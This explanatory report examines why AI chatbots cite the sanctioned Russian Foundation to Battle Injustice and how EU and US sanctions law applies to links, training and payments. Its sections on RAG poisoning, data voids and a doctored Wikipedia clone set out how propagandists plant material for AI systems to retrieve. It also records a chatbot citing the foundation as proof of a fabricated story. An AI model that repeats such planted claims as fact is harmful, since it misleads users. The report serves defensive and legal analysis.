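# Sanctions, platform responsibility and the responses to Demos's 2026 findings on chatbots and Russian propaganda

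## The Foundation to Battle Injustice and how a chatbot comes to cite it

The Foundation to Battle Injustice, or r-FBI, is a Russian influence operation that presents itself as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it in March 2021. He also led the Wagner mercenary group and created the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that ran fake social media accounts during the 2016 US presidential election. The EU and the United States have both sanctioned the foundation. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported that five AI models had sometimes treated it as a legitimate source. Besides the technical question, this finding raises the legal question of what a company must do when its product quotes, links to or repeats a sanctioned organisation.

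An asset freeze blocks a listed party's property and forbids anyone to give that party money or other economic resources. A broadcasting ban, a separate EU sanction, forbids distributing the content of named media outlets or helping others to distribute it. How either might apply to a chatbot depends partly on how the foundation's material reached the chatbot and what the chatbot did with it.

### The foundation and its stories

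The Foundation to Battle Injustice describes itself as an NGO that exposes discrimination and censorship and investigates cases of persecution, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The Council of the European Union calls it a "fake human-rights defence NGO" in *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2025), which placed it under sanctions.

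The foundation's leadership since Prigozhin's death in August 2023 is less well documented. According to a May 2025 report by VIGINUM, the foreign digital interference unit of the French defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), the manager is reportedly Oksana Vovk, a Russian citizen who spent two years in prison in the United States for money laundering and now uses the name Mira Terada. The French text puts this in the conditional, which usually marks a claim as unconfirmed. She reportedly also runs the BRICS Journalists Association, a sister body that the EU listed at the same time.

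In *“Pashinyan’s illness,” “looming war with Russia,” and “gas chambers on Mount Ararat”*, the Russian investigative outlet The Insider says that Russia's presidential administration controls the foundation. Its reporters obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a contractor that produces propaganda for the administration, and one of the contractor's progress reports came with updates on a foundation story. This is consistent with Kremlin control but does not prove it, since a contractor may well track stories it did not commission.

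The foundation publishes interviews and what it calls investigations in English, German, French and Russian. *Still marching on(line)*, a study by Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues of the 2025 Moldovan election campaign, lists the foundation's recurring themes as political corruption, political repression, corrupt courts, paedophilia and discrimination. The articles are aimed at both the left and the right. One alleges that Ukrainian soldiers and police torture women, and another is an interview with an American pastor about the loss of traditional values. Nazari and colleagues infer that the foundation has no doctrine to promote and wants mainly to erode trust in Western governments. Its accusations tend to be extreme. It accused French soldiers of kidnapping children from Niger after the 2023 coup there, and Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, of owning a business that sold Ukrainian children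 to paedophiles.

### How the stories travel

Few people would see these articles if they appeared only on the foundation's own site. Much of their reach comes from other sites and accounts, and especially from an operation that Microsoft's analysts named Storm-1516. It has been active since August 2023 and specialises in fabricated scandals, usually with a staged or AI-generated video as evidence. It has produced more than 190 such stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

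Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024), in *Writers of the Storm*, concluded that Storm-1516 and the foundation behave too much alike for coincidence or shared aims to explain. It is less clear what each contributes. The EU's text describes the foundation as amplifying Storm-1516's stories, while Meduza's summary says that it may also produce them. The evidence for amplification is better, because SGDSN's report documents members and contributors of the foundation and its sister association relaying nearly every Storm-1516 story. No one outside Russia knows for certain who directs Storm-1516. Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), and Western officials told Bloomberg that Russian military intelligence backs it.

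The distribution chain is better understood, because VIGINUM reconstructed it from 77 operations that ended in March 2025. A story starts with a video. In 45 of the 77 cases, a throwaway social media account posted it, often in the name of an invented whistleblower. In others, the video was posted by a paid influencer or by one of the fake local news sites in a network called CopyCop. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia, runs that network. It had at least 293 sites by March 2025, and he fills them with real news articles reworded by AI tools.

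In at least half of the operations, the operators then laundered the story by placing an article about the video in a foreign news outlet, most often in Africa or the Middle East. They usually paid for the placement. One outlet, The South African, admitted taking about €620 through an intermediary. Friendly influencers spread the article as though it were independent reporting, and Russian state media and other propaganda networks then picked it up. The foundation uses some of the same channels and publishes part of its "investigations" on CopyCop sites.

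In 2025, according to The Insider, Storm-1516 launched a claim that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought luxury property in Marseille, and the foundation published it too. Armenian media and prominent figures in the diaspora repeated the claim, and Pashinyan's wife and then Pashinyan himself had to deny it. The Social Design Agency reported the episode to its client as a success.

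Some sites outside Storm-1516 also reprint or build on the foundation's work. Nazari and colleagues name VT Foreign Policy, The Intel Drop and a site that calls itself London Times. A regular contributor to VT Foreign Policy bases articles on the foundation's reports and links back to them. A search engine can therefore index a single accusation on dozens of pages, most with addresses that don't show where it began.

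### Two routes into an answer

A language model can pick up a claim in training or at the moment someone asks a question.

During training, a developer adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. The model retains patterns and associations, including many facts and some falsehoods, rather than the pages themselves. Without a search tool, it cannot reliably tell which page a statement came from. A claim that appears often enough in the training text may resurface months later without a source. At least some Russian propagandists are aiming for this. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Social Design Agency's documents describe an imitation Wikipedia in German, with more than 200,000 pages by early 2026 and a monthly target for "training" AI platforms on doctored articles.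 The Insider cautions that the contractor may have exaggerated its figures. A target in a sales report is also not evidence that any AI company trained on those pages.

The other route is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which the system searches for documents, often on the live web, and the model writes its answer from the results. A page can influence an answer soon after a search engine indexes it, without any change to the model. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) uses the term "RAG poisoning" for planting misleading material online so that AI systems will retrieve and repeat it. Carl Miller is the lead author of the Demos study, which concerns this second route.

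Suppose a user asks whether people close to Ukraine's president run cryptocurrency mines that are draining the country's power grid. The question and the search results below are invented, though the foundation did publish an accusation of this kind. Companies build their systems differently and disclose few details, but the sequence of steps is broadly the same.

The system first determines whether to search. If it does, it turns the question into one or more short queries, perhaps "Zelensky crypto mining power grid". Such a query uses the words of the accusation, which tilts the results slightly towards pages that make it and away from sober reporting about Russian strikes on power stations.

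A search engine then returns a ranked list of pages, which might include a newspaper article on Ukraine's cryptocurrency laws, an energy agency's account of damage to the grid, the foundation's "investigation", and copies of it on two other sites. The ranking reflects how closely each page fits the query and how authoritative it appears. The pages are not checked against a sanctions register, unless the company has added an exclusion list of sites that its system must not retrieve or cite.

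Next, software splits the pages into passages, selects the few that fit best, and adds them to the model's input with the user's question. This removes much of the context, so a passage from the foundation's article might contain several figures and a reference to unnamed officials, with only a title and a web address to identify the publisher.

The model then writes its answer from these passages and its training data, and the system attaches links. Three of the five pages carry the same story, which looks like corroboration unless something shows that two are copies of the third. If the training data included enough news coverage of Prigozhin's foundation, the model may connect the name to him and include that in its answer.

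### Data voids and optimisation

For most questions about the war in Ukraine, the foundation's page would have to compete with plenty of good reporting in the search results. The risk is greater in a data void, a topic with so few reliable sources that a search returns mostly unreliable ones. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) contrasts two cases from tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims to AI developers. When asked about the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press covered at length, every chatbot except the Chinese DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. When asked about Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish F-16 instructor supposedly killed in a Russian strike in January 2025, several chatbots reported his death as fact. Before the story appeared, the name was associated online with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to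 the United States.

The Hansen case suggests why fabrication suits this purpose so well. An invented event creates a data void because no honest reporter has written about it. Until a fact-checker does, the only pages that match the query are those that contain the false story. This problem is broader in smaller languages, which have fewer reliable pages on almost every subject.

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the commercial practice of making content more likely to be retrieved or cited by AI systems. It grew out of search engine optimisation, and most of it is ordinary marketing for companies that want chatbots to mention their products. Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that the work includes writing new material for brands and editing existing material on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the business. Broadly, they try to make pages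 easy for software to read and to make them look authoritative.

Miller argues that the foundation's pages are open to the crawlers that collect text for AI systems, and that its articles are full of statistics and apparent sources and express little doubt. These features don't show whether the foundation wrote the articles with machines in mind, because many ordinary websites are open to crawlers and confident prose full of figures also persuades human readers. Miller is concerned that a state could borrow the methods of GEO companies, but he does not accuse those companies of working for Russia.

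### What the answer does with the material

The answer to the question about cryptocurrency mines might present the foundation's claim in several ways, which differ in the harm they do and possibly in their legal status.

- It may repeat the claim, either as fact or as a respectable position in a debate. This needs no link, and it can happen through training alone.
- It may cite the foundation's own site, which shows the foundation to the user as a source and offers a way to reach it.
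- It may cite a third-party copy, such as a CopyCop site. The user may never see the foundation's name, and an exclusion list that contains only the foundation's address will not stop it.
- It may cite the foundation in order to debunk it, explaining who founded the organisation and why the accusation is false.

A chatbot can repeat a false claim and cite the foundation in the same answer. When Demos asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini about processed human flesh in Ukrainian meat supplies, the model cited a foundation article as evidence that the story was true. A tester who only counts links would score that answer the same as one that cited the article to debunk it. Searching only for the foundation's address would also miss any copies of its articles on other sites. NewsGuard found a similar problem in May 2025 with the Pravda network, a large group of Russian propaganda sites. Some chatbots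 had stopped citing the network's addresses but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other unreliable sites.

It also matters which product the tester questions. Developers reach an API model through a programming interface and decide whether it can search the web, what standing instructions it receives and what filters to put around it. With a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, the company makes those choices and can change them from one week to the next. OpenAI and Mistral both drew this distinction when Nilsson-Julien asked them about the Demos results.

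An API test does not always make a company's chatbot look worse than it is. The chatbot usually has more safeguards than the API model, but it may also search the web more often, and a model without a search tool cannot retrieve the foundation's latest article. The public also uses API models through products that other companies build on them. Those products may lack the original chatbot's safeguards, and customers may not know which model is answering.

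## What EU sanctions forbid, from the 2022 broadcasting bans to the foundation's listing

The EU has frozen the foundation's assets but does not appear to have banned the foundation's content. People who call the foundation a "sanctioned source" tend to overlook this distinction, perhaps because the EU's best-known measures against Russian media, those on RT and Sputnik, are content bans.

### The ban on RT and Sputnik

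On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU added Article 2f to Regulation 833/2014, the bloc's main set of economic sanctions on Russia. The Council consists of ministers from the member states and adopts all EU sanctions. The new article barred "operators" from broadcasting anything by the outlets listed in Annex XV, initially Sputnik and five RT services.

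The prohibition also covers companies that help broadcast this content. Operators may not "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to broadcast" it "by any means such as cable, satellite, IP-TV" or the internet, in the wording the Court of Justice of the EU quotes in *Traugott Ickeroth* (2026). The words "such as" make the list open, so the prohibition could cover a means of distribution that nobody had in mind in 2022.

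The Council has added outlets to Annex XV several times. Powell (2024) reported in *Four more Russian media outlets banned from broadcasting in the EU* that it had added Voice of Europe, RIA Novosti, Izvestia and Rossiyskaya Gazeta. It added eight more in February 2025, according to the page *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine* from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

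In 2022 the European Commission interpreted the EU's broadcasting ban as covering search results, which was not obvious at the time. The Commission publishes guidance on sanctions, but this guidance cannot change the law. In a letter to Google that March, which became public through the Lumen database of takedown requests, it wrote that search engines had to keep links to RT's and Sputnik's sites, and short text descriptions of their content, out of the results shown to users in the EU. It reasoned that a search engine plays a decisive part in spreading content because it brings pages to people who would not otherwise have found them. Other media could still quote RT to show readers what kind of information it published, provided this was not a pretext for redistributing it.

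A chatbot with a search tool displays much the same things as a search engine, a link and a short description of the linked page. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), compares the position of chatbot companies with Google's in 2022. If the Commission was right about search engines, a link to RT is probably still unlawful when a language model writes the description beside it. But the Commission's letter was an interpretation, and Google complied with it rather than contest it in court.

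RT's French channel challenged the ban itself in *RT France v Council* (T-125/22), but the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld it on 27 July 2022. The judges accepted that the ban restricted freedom of expression but found the restriction justified because it had a basis in law, was temporary and reversible, and served to protect public order and security in the EU. They also relied on evidence that the Russian leadership controlled RT France and that the channel had used its programmes to support the invasion. The ban still let the channel's staff do research and interviews. In 2025 the EU's courts also dismissed claims by internet service providers that the bans violated their rights, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2025-4* (2025) records.

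These rulings make the bans hard to challenge directly. They give less guidance on chatbots, because *RT France* concerned a television channel's own programmes. The judges did not have to decide whether the bans apply when another company's software paraphrases one of the channel's articles or cites it to refute it.

### The Saarbrücken blog

A later case shows how far a broadcasting ban can extend beyond the outlet itself, and that official guidance may not hold up. Prosecutors in Saarbrücken, Germany, brought criminal proceedings against three people over a blog that showed videos from RT's German channel. The blog was free to read but had raised €60,000 in donations, according to Global Sanctions' *Advocate General Norkus opinion on meaning of “operator” in Reg 833* (2026). The regional court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether such private individuals were "operators".

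The regulation does not define "operator". In an answer given in March 2022 and still in place the next year, the European Commission (2023) took it to mean anyone "exercising a commercial or professional activity". In February 2026 the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Norkus, proposed a wider meaning. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it would cover any person who manages or controls a communication service, whether or not they seek a profit. The Court ruled in July, and Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) says the judgment disagreed with the Commission's guidance. Two weeks later the European Commission (2026) rewrote its answer to match the ruling. The Court of Justice of the EU (2026) noted in its press release that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

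The meaning of "operator" hardly matters for an AI company, because OpenAI or Google acts commercially on any reading of the term. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's answer is a broadcast or contributes to one. The best available authority on this is the Commission's 2022 letter, though *Traugott Ickeroth* shows that the judges may read the same article differently from the Commission.

### A separate regime, with a separate ban

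The sanctions on the foundation come from a different law, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642 of 8 October 2024* (2024). It covers what the EU calls Russia's destabilising activities, which include sabotage, interference in elections and the manipulation of information. EU sanctions usually combine a decision, which commits the member states to a policy, with a regulation, which binds companies and individuals directly.

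The regulation originally contained an asset freeze but no power over content. Article 2 freezes the assets of the parties listed in Annex I and bans providing them with "funds or economic resources", directly or indirectly.

The Council of the EU added new powers in May 2025 through *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/963 of 20 May 2025* (2025) and a matching regulation. One of these powers is a broadcasting ban, now Article 1c of Regulation 2024/2642, which follows the wording of Article 2f almost exactly. The ban has its own list of outlets, Annex V. It suspends their broadcasting licences and forbids anyone to advertise in their content. The Council justified the ban by pointing to outlets under the "permanent direct or indirect control of the Russian leadership".

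It also described operators broadly, and Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board reproduces that description in its *Russia Hybrid Threats Regime*. Bloggers and influencers count as operators if they gain from advertising, donations or a growing number of followers.

Annex V contained no names when the Council created it, and it still contained none ten months later, in the consolidated text of 16 March 2026. The Council can add names at any time, so a company has to check the current version to know its position.

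### The foundation's entry

The Council of the EU listed the foundation through *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443 of 15 July 2025* (2025) and a regulation of the same date. The foundation is entry 14 among the organisations in Annex I of Regulation 2024/2642. The entry gives its creation date as 23 March 2021 and its web address as fondfbr.ru.

In its brief statement of reasons, the Council cites Prigozhin's role as founder, the foundation's operations against France and Ukraine (including the Niger kidnapping story), and its amplification of Storm-1516's work since his death. The Council concludes from these that the foundation carries out policies attributable to the Russian government by engaging in or facilitating "coordinated information manipulation and interference".

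Annex I is the asset-freeze list. *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the consequences as an asset freeze, a ban on providing funds or economic resources and, for individuals, a travel ban. It does not list a ban on the foundation's content.

The foundation does not seem to be on the older media list, Annex XV, either. The Council has sanctioned Voice of Europe in both ways, banning its broadcasts in May 2024 and freezing its assets under a separate entry in Annex I, dated May 2025. The Council listed the foundation eight weeks after giving itself a new power to ban content, but did not use that power. Perhaps it thought the evidence fell short. The reasons for the new ban refer to media outlets under the Russian leadership's permanent control, and the foundation's entry contains no such finding about its current management. Or perhaps the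 Council did not think of a self-described human rights group's website as a broadcaster.

The regulation allows the Council to add anyone who facilitates Russian information manipulation to Annex I. This is a criterion for listing and creates no offence for anyone else, even though a chatbot that repeats a fabricated story might seem to facilitate manipulation. Citing the foundation by mistake is also very different from the conduct the Council has used the criterion against. In May 2025 it applied it to Stark Industries, a web-hosting company that it accused of selling services meant to hide Russian operations from European police.

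The regime has grown quickly. By October 2026 it covered 80 individuals and 20 organisations, and the EU extended it to 9 October 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027* (2026). In November the Council added the Social Design Agency, the Kremlin contractor whose reports mention the foundation's stories. The agency had been under other EU sanctions since 2023. Martin (2026), in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*, explains that the practical effects are similar, but the newer regime gives the EU extra tools, such as a ban on dealings in servers and network equipment. A single sanctioned organisation can therefore be subject to several sets of rules.

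### Is attention an economic resource?

If only the asset freeze applies, the position of AI companies depends largely on the meaning of "economic resources". Regulation 2024/2642 defines these as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, that are not funds "but may be used to obtain funds, goods or services". Office space and computers qualify. A trademark also qualifies, because its owner can sell or license it.

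A link in a chatbot's answer also gives the foundation readers. This arguably falls under Article 2, which covers indirect benefits, because a website with advertisements or a donation button can turn visitors into money. When the Council described who is an operator, it listed a growing follower base alongside advertising income as a form of economic gain.

A link to the foundation's site probably does not count as making an asset available to it. In *Afrasiabi* (2011), a case about an industrial furnace for Iran, the Court of Justice interpreted "making available" broadly, to cover the acts by which a listed party obtains full power to dispose of an asset. A link gives the foundation no such power over anything. The foundation cannot sell the reader, who may leave at any time. If it earns money from the visit, that money comes from an advertiser or a donor, and the asset freeze applies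 to them directly.

The structure of the law also supports the narrower reading. If an asset freeze already prohibited distributing a listed party's content, the Council would have had little reason to create a separate broadcasting ban. The broad reading would also apply to a newspaper, fact-checker or university researcher who linked to the foundation's site, and nothing in the regulation suggests that the Council intended that. However, no court seems to have ruled on the question for a chatbot, and an official could still base an argument for the broad reading on the words "indirectly" and "for the benefit of".

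### Five things an AI company might do

The table applies both measures to five acts. The middle column shows the law that binds companies now. The right-hand column shows what would change if the Council added the foundation to Annex V or Annex XV. It is also a rough guide to the current rules for RT and the other banned outlets.

| Act | Asset freeze | Broadcasting ban |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on the foundation's pages | Does not apply, unless the company pays for them | Probably does not apply |
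| Repeating a claim without a link | Does not apply | Doubtful for a paraphrase, more likely for copied text |
| Linking to the foundation's site | Probably does not apply | Probably applies, on the Commission's 2022 view of search engines |
| Citing a third-party copy | Probably does not apply, unless the site's owner is also listed | Probably applies to a full copy |
| Paying the foundation or selling it a service | Applies to payments and very probably to sales | Applies only to advertising in its content |

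A company that copies the foundation's public pages to train a model gives the foundation nothing. The foundation's copyright in its articles is presumably an intangible asset, which the freeze covers, but the regulation defines freezing an asset as preventing its use to obtain money, goods or services. The foundation obtains none of these when a company takes its articles for free. A licence fee would be different, because the foundation would then be using its copyright to obtain money.

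Under a broadcasting ban, a prosecutor would have to argue that training a model on a listed outlet's pages contributes to a later broadcast. The connection is weak, since a model does not store the pages. If a model reproduced one of the outlet's articles almost word for word, the prosecutor would more naturally target the answer, since the text reaches the public through it.

If a chatbot falsely asserts, without naming a source, that Ukrainian officials run secret cryptocurrency mines, it may mislead the user, but it does not change the foundation's finances. Repeating the claim therefore does not breach an asset freeze, even if a listed party made it first.

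A broadcasting ban covers "content by" a listed party, but the regulation does not define content. The Commission included short descriptions in its letter to Google, which suggests a broad reading, at least where the description accompanies a link. A paraphrase without a link is a weaker case and harder to prove, because many copies and shared stories are in circulation and a prosecutor would need to show that the sentence on the screen was the foundation's content in particular.

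The asset freeze probably does not prohibit links, for the reasons above. That is true whether the chatbot presents the page as reliable or as propaganda, although the difference matters a good deal to the user.

The position would reverse if the foundation were under a broadcasting ban, and a change of list would matter most here. The Commission's letter dealt with links to banned outlets' sites, and a chatbot's source list works much like a page of search results. Context might then matter, and a company could compare an answer that debunks the foundation to a newspaper article that quotes RT to show readers what RT publishes. But the Commission made that allowance for media outlets, and it is unclear whether it extends to automated answers.

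**Citing a copy.** An asset freeze applies to people and organisations, so it doesn't cover a republished article unless money or another resource reaches a listed party through the site. Annex I also lists other organisations, including the BRICS Journalists Association, the foundation's sister body; Tigerweb, the Crimean company that runs the network of sites the Council calls "Portal Kombat"; and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that the Council accuses of supporting hundreds of fake news sites. Paying any of them would be as unlawful as paying the foundation, and linking to them raises the same question as linking to fondfbr.ru.

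A broadcasting ban applies to an outlet's content wherever it appears. The defendants in Saarbrücken had posted RT's videos on their own blog. Reposting is already a problem with banned outlets, and Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that the site azerbaycan.com had reposted. It is less clear how much of the original a copy must keep for the ban to apply. A full reprint is still RT's content, but an article by another writer that borrows one allegation may not be.

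**Paying and selling.** The asset freeze bars an AI company from paying the foundation for its archive, sharing subscription or advertising income with it as a publisher, or commissioning articles from it. The ban applies to payments of any size. It also covers payments through an intermediary, because Article 2 includes indirect benefits.

Selling to the foundation is nearly as risky. If it buys a subscription, it pays with frozen funds, and the regulation prohibits any transfer of those. Access to a capable model may also be an economic resource, since the foundation could use it to produce translations or articles of commercial value. Article 3 offers some support for this view. It lets national authorities permit transactions necessary for telecommunications services by EU operators, and this exception would have little point if services and the payments for them always fell outside the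 freeze. The regulation has no similar exception for AI services. A free account is the least certain case, because no payment takes place and it is debatable whether a few answers from a chatbot are an asset that anyone could use to obtain something else.

### What a company must know

A company that breaches the regulation has a defence under Article 10 if it "did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect" that it was doing so. But the preamble to the original regulation of October 2024 (Council of the EU, 2024) requires companies to take account of publicly available information, and a company that has skipped simple checks cannot rely on the defence.

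The foundation's own site is easy to check, because its address is in the official entry and the Commission keeps a public electronic list of everyone under an EU asset freeze. Banks routinely screen their customers against this list. The defence exists for cases that are harder to detect, such as a customer who opens an account in a false name or a payment to an unfamiliar website whose owner turns out to be a front.

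ISD named the foundation among DeepSeek's sources in October 2025, and Demos published its results in July 2026. After that publicity, a company would find it harder to say that it had never heard of the foundation. But if a link does not make an economic resource available, a company that links to the foundation does not violate the freeze, even if it knows the foundation is under sanctions.

The circumvention rule, in Article 9, works within the same limits. It prohibits people from knowingly taking part in activities whose object or effect is to get around the sanctions. They can break the rule without intending that result, if they are aware that it is possible and accept it. An AI company that suspected a content supplier of passing money to the foundation, and kept paying, could fall under this rule. A company that knows its chatbot sometimes repeats the foundation's stories is in a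 different position, because the rule requires an existing prohibition to circumvent, and at present the only one concerns assets. Under a broadcasting ban, a company that knew of copies and kept serving them would face more legal risk.

### Who would bring a case

Member states, not the Commission, penalise companies that breach sanctions. Each state names its own authorities and sets its own penalties, which Article 15 requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The regulation's list of national contacts gives the foreign ministry for France and the economics ministry for Germany. Two countries could therefore disagree on whether the same chatbot answer breaches sanctions, at least until the Court of Justice settled the matter.

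Directive 2024/1226 has made criminal penalties more uniform. Member states had until May 2025 to put it into national law, and they must treat certain intentional breaches as crimes, including providing funds or economic resources to a listed party. For the most serious offences by companies, the maximum fine must be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Member states may choose not to criminalise breaches worth less than €10,000. In countries that use this exception, an ordinary chatbot subscription would seldom lead to a criminal case, though it could still bring an administrative penalty. Germany also treats breaches of Article 2f as crimes, and the owners of a blog have faced prosecution on that basis.

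Under Article 19, the regulation applies to any business that a company does "in whole or in part within the Union". This would include an American or Chinese company's chatbot service for users in Paris or Warsaw. Mistral, as a French company, has to comply wherever it operates. It is more doubtful that the regulation covers a non-EU company's training in a Texas data centre, although that company's sales in Europe would still be subject to it.

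It is not clear from the public record whether any national authority has acted against an AI company over a sanctioned source, and authorities need not announce an inquiry. In October 2025 the law was unsettled enough that Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission to clarify how sanctions apply when chatbots cite sanctioned Russian state media. The Commission's existing guidance on broadcasting bans would be a natural place for an answer. That answer would not settle the matter for the foundation unless the Commission also covered links to organisations that are only under an asset freeze, or the Council added the foundation to one of its media lists.

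## What US and British sanctions forbid

Four of the five companies whose models Demos tested are American, so US law governs most of what they do. However, it is doubtful that the United States has sanctioned the foundation. Nilsson-Julien says it is under both US and EU sanctions but gives no date or legal basis for the US sanctions, and public sanctions databases show no US listing.

### Is the foundation on the American list?

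The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the Specially Designated Nationals list, the main American register of people and organisations under sanctions. An entry names the party and the sanctions programme, which is usually based on a presidential executive order. A separate official notice gives the reasons for the listing.

The foundation does not seem to have an entry. Base's *Foundation to Battle Injustice*, a profile from a company that compiles sanctions data, gives "No Match" for a direct search of OFAC's list in late April 2026. Base found the foundation on five other lists, two from the EU and the others from France, Belgium and Monaco. OpenSanctions, a database that supplies some of Base's data, shows only the EU listing.

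OFAC could have added the foundation between April and July, when Nilsson-Julien's article appeared, so a company would need to search the current list. But the claim may also come from confusing two names. AI Analytics' *The Foundation for National Values Protection* reproduces the OFAC entry for a different Russian body also linked to Prigozhin. That entry cites Executive Order 13848, the 2018 order on foreign interference in US elections, along with programmes on cyber operations and Ukraine. It also names Alexander Malkevich. According to a 2021 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, OFAC listed him under the same order. Prigozhin founded the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021 too, which would make the two bodies easy to mix up.

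An organisation can also come under US sanctions without appearing on the list. US Treasury's *Treasury Designates Entities Involved in Raising Funds for Violent Extremists* (2024) explains that OFAC's rules automatically block an organisation if listed parties own 50 per cent or more of it. Prigozhin was on the list himself, but he died in 2023. The rule also depends on ownership rather than control, and a foundation does not normally have owners.

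The analysis of US law below therefore mostly describes what would follow if OFAC listed the foundation. The rules already apply to part of the network around it. The Treasury has sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (the Moscow think tank on the EU's list) and its director, Valery Korovin, according to GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network*.

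### What blocking means

"Blocking" is the American term for an asset freeze, and it goes further than a European freeze. In the US Treasury's standard wording, OFAC's regulations "generally prohibit all transactions" by Americans, or within the United States, that involve a blocked party's property, unless OFAC grants a licence or an exemption applies. The prohibition includes giving the party funds, goods or services and receiving any from it.

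The word "services" removes some of the doubt that exists under the EU regulation, where it is debatable whether a free chatbot account is an "economic resource". An American company that knowingly gave a blocked organisation an account would be providing a service, whether or not the organisation could make money from the answers.

OFAC can also fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, and wilful violations are crimes. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

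Suppliers to listed groups can be listed themselves. In August 2026 OFAC listed Autistici Inventati, a collective that provides web hosting and encrypted communications to far-left groups. JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) reports that the collective's users included the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US, the UK and the EU class as a terrorist organisation. OFAC said that the collective vetted the groups it served. The case is very different from that of a search tool that happens to pick up a propaganda page, but it shows that OFAC regards ordinary internet services as support when a listed group receives them.

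US sanctions can also apply to foreign companies. Mistral, which is not a US company, could violate them if it caused a US bank to process a payment to a blocked party.

The ban on services probably doesn't cover a link, because of an exemption that EU law lacks. Without that exemption, it might, since a chatbot that sends readers to the foundation's site does something the foundation wants, and some American companies charge clients for the same service.

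### The exemption for information

The president's power to block property comes mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress limited that power in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which it broadened in 1994. The amendment, now at 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), denies the president authority to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials". It covers materials in any format, including publications, films and news wire feeds, whether or not the exchange is commercial.

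An American company imports a publication when its chatbot fetches one of the foundation's articles from a Russian server to answer a user in Ohio, and exports one when the chatbot shows a passage from the article to a user in Paris. A link is the address of a publication, so a ban on links would restrict the flow of information at least indirectly. The exemption therefore probably protects quoting and linking, and it does not depend on whether the chatbot treats the article as reliable.

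Two rulings from 2020 support a broad reading of "indirectly". The first Trump administration had used the 1977 act to prohibit business dealings with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, but federal courts in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the prohibitions. The government argued that it was regulating commercial transactions, not videos, but the judges found that cutting off TikTok's business would also cut off what its users posted. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned a platform with millions of American users rather than a party on OFAC's list.

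OFAC reads the exemption more narrowly. Its Iran regulations, which several other programmes copy, limit the exemption to material "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. The exemption does not cover paying for work that does not yet exist, helping to produce or market material, or making a "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" to it.

The courts have largely accepted the rule about unfinished work. In 1990 a New York court let the Treasury stop the broadcaster ABC from paying Cuba for the right to televise the 1991 Pan American Games, which had not yet happened. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold software and tailored advice to Iranian companies. The court deferred to OFAC's interpretation of the exemption. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to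 agencies' interpretations of the law, so OFAC's reading is now somewhat easier to challenge.

The rule about alteration seems to pose more of a problem for chatbots, which rarely reproduce a source word for word. In 2003 OFAC said that an American engineering society could not edit papers by Iranian authors without a licence, because editing was a service to them. Publishers sued, and in December 2004 OFAC issued a general licence that allowed most ordinary publishing work. OFAC had originally objected to improving a manuscript on behalf of an author under sanctions. A chatbot paraphrases the foundation's article for a user, without any request from the foundation. An American newspaper does much the same when it summarises a statement by a sanctioned official. OFAC would have to interpret its rule much more broadly to prohibit such paraphrasing, though no court appears to have considered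 the question for AI.

### The five acts under US law

If OFAC listed the foundation, training a model on its public pages would probably remain lawful, because the company would be importing existing publications and paying nothing for them. One could argue that the company was dealing in the foundation's copyright, which is property, but the exemption would mean little if Americans could import a text but not copy or analyse it.

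Repeating a claim without a link involves no transaction with the foundation, so blocking does not apply. The exemption probably covers links to the foundation's site and citations of third-party copies. Because it protects information from any source, it would also cover citing a copy on the site of another listed party, such as the Center for Geopolitical Expertise.

Selling the foundation a chatbot subscription without a licence would be unlawful. On OFAC's reading, the exemption doesn't cover the sale, because the chatbot's answers don't exist when the customer signs up and because writing articles on request helps to create new material. The same reasoning applies to commissioning articles from the foundation. A donation or a share of advertising income would also be unlawful, since neither is payment for a finished publication.

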